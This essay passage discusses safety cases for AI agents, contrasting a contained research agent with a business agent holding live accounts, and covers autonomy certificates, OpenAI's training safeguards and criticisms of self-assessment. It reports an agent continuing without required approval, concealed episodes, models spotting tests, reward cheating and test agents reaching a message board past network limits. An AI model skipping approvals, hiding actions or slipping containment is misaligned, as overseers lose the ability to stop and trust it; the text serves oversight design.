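| | Research agent | Business agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Trains small models on a public dataset | Answers customers, issues refunds and orders stock |
| Access | A container with no credentials or internet, and fixed limits on storage, processes and time | Live email, payment and supplier accounts, and the open internet |
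| Likely harm if nobody stops it | A wasted run or a false result | Leaked customer data, wrong payments or an attack on another company |
| Main argument | Containment | Oversight and trustworthiness |
| Finding that would defeat the argument | The agent reaches something outside the container. | One unacceptable act finishes before anyone can stop it. |

Both agents would be in the highest risk tier of Liu and colleagues' scheme, but its more detailed scores would distinguish them. These scores include whether people can reverse the agent's actions, how many systems it can reach and how many people it could harm.

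For the research agent, the log and switch mainly save money. If its computing budget is $3,000 and the container works, an unwatched run can waste at most that much, so the safety case doesn't need the 68% figure. Fixed limits would also have contained the AI Scientist's runaway processes and disk use. The developer still has to deal with false results, for example by requiring, as part of the scope, that a qualified person repeat the main experiment before anyone publishes or uses the results.

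The business agent can't do its job inside a sealed container, and it has enough access to do harm. Its developer could still limit that harm, which would leave less for the other arguments to prove. If the payment company caps refunds at $500 a day, wrong refunds that go unnoticed for a week cost at most $3,500. If the email service holds each message for ten minutes, a monitor has time to catch a leak before the message is sent. Both limits have to be outside the agent's control, or it may treat them as obstacles.

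Some harms remain that no cap covers, such as an agent misusing the open internet to attack another company. For these, the safety case depends on the agent being trustworthy or on someone stopping it quickly, and the concealed episodes in the earlier example show that relying on someone to stop it might offer little protection. Liu and colleagues' scheme puts an agent in the top tier if it has one high score, however low its other scores are, so that an average can't hide a critical weakness. A reviewer could judge a safety case the same way and not let excellent records make up for an untested switch.

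### Autonomy certificates and assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose a related document, an autonomy certificate, which describes how independently an agent behaves. A third-party body would issue it to the agent's developer, and other developers and agents could use it to learn what to expect from the agent. The developer would argue for a particular level of autonomy in an "autonomy case", which is similar to a safety case but has a narrower conclusion.

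Certificates would be especially useful when agents work together. Suppose a company's purchasing agent hands a job to an outside agent. If the outside agent is at Level 4, someone has to be available to approve its actions. If it is at Level 5, the company knows that nobody will be able to correct the agent halfway through, and might restrict what the agent can buy.

Part of the evidence would come from Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluations, which measure how little help an agent needs to pass. Ordinary benchmarks measure only whether an agent succeeds alone, so they don't show how it would work with a user.

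This test measures what help an agent needs, but a safety case also has to cover what the agent does when help is available. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently continued when it should have asked for permission. A Level 4 product built on such a model might behave almost like a Level 5 one. A certificate should therefore also depend on tests that give the agent a reason to skip an approval and record whether it does.

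Even an accurate certificate would support only the part of a safety case that describes the system. The developer would still have to make the rest of the argument, because the certificate wouldn't show that the agent is safe. The research agent and the business agent could both hold a Level 5 certificate even if only one of them could empty a bank account.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

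OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Ideally, the documentation would meet the standard of a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because models behave in new and unexpected ways at each level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

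The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the first guidelines, several of which match claims in the argument for a Level 5 agent. Developers would store agents' transcripts where records can't be changed once written. They would also monitor agents live, aiming to catch as many harmful acts as possible. A priority alert would call someone on duty and automatically pause the run, so that person wouldn't have to press anything to stop it.

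Other guidelines concern whether the model can be trusted. Developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating. They would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop the work if that rate passed set limits. The automated graders that score a model during training wouldn't see its written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide things there.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by OpenAI's staff or customers, so they don't provide a safety case for a business agent with live accounts. They are mostly a list of good practices, and Buhl and colleagues would count such a list as a safety case only if the developer explained why following it makes the risk acceptable. Thezvi doubts the guidelines would be enough but thinks following them fully would be a huge improvement on current practice. That seems fair, since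 the July test had hardly any of these protections.

By November, OpenAI had gone further with its own research. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case. Control Room could help enforce this by refusing to run jobs without permission. OpenAI hasn't published how many of these cases its reviewers reject, and a process that approved everything would add paperwork without improving safety.

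At the end of that month, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested comparing models by using other tests alongside perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity may help show how capable a model is, but a developer would need separate evidence that people can notice and stop what it does.

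### Criticisms of safety cases

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. One danger is that a developer who wants to release a product has a reason to report the drills that went well and explain away those that didn't. The structure of a safety case helps a little, because every claim is supposed to have evidence, which makes gaps easier to spot. It helps more if the developer states in advance what would refute each claim and gives the reviewer every test result. The reviewer should also be able to run new tests, because the developer may never have tried one that the agent would fail.

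A safety case can also miss hazards that nobody imagined. If OpenAI had written one for ExploitGym in the spring of 2026, it would probably have claimed that the agents couldn't communicate or reach the internet, and the network design would have seemed to support this. The claim would have been false within weeks, but writing it down could still have helped. When a team saw the agents using their message board in late May, this would have refuted the case, and the test could have lost its approval automatically, without staff having to decide on 27 June whether the same behaviour was serious enough to stop.

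This reply works only if the people who see the problem know about the safety case and can suspend it. A document that was only filed away wouldn't have brought the message board to the attention of OpenAI's leaders. Perez argues that people should treat failure in complex systems as normal. For a safety case, that would mean adding limits that still hold if one of its main claims is wrong.

The hardest criticism to answer is that developers judge themselves. OpenAI's decisions may go to its Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but both bodies belong to the same organisation. Competition also discourages caution. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind rivals.

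Other industries give outside reviewers real power. A nuclear regulator, for example, has to approve the safety case before it licenses a plant. Buhl and colleagues recommend independent review for AI too, but most of the expertise is inside the companies, and a review based on judgement leaves more room for favouritism than a check against fixed rules. They also see this expertise as a reason to make companies prove their systems are safe. That is a good reason for developers to write the safety case, but it doesn't justify letting them approve it.

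There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most people who work with them consider them effective. Such evidence is hard to collect in industries where disasters are rare, but it may be easier to collect for agents, because minor harmful episodes are common enough to count. If a safety case predicts that staff will stop 68% of these episodes and the company's records show that they stopped only 40%, the reviewer can withdraw approval before a serious episode occurs.
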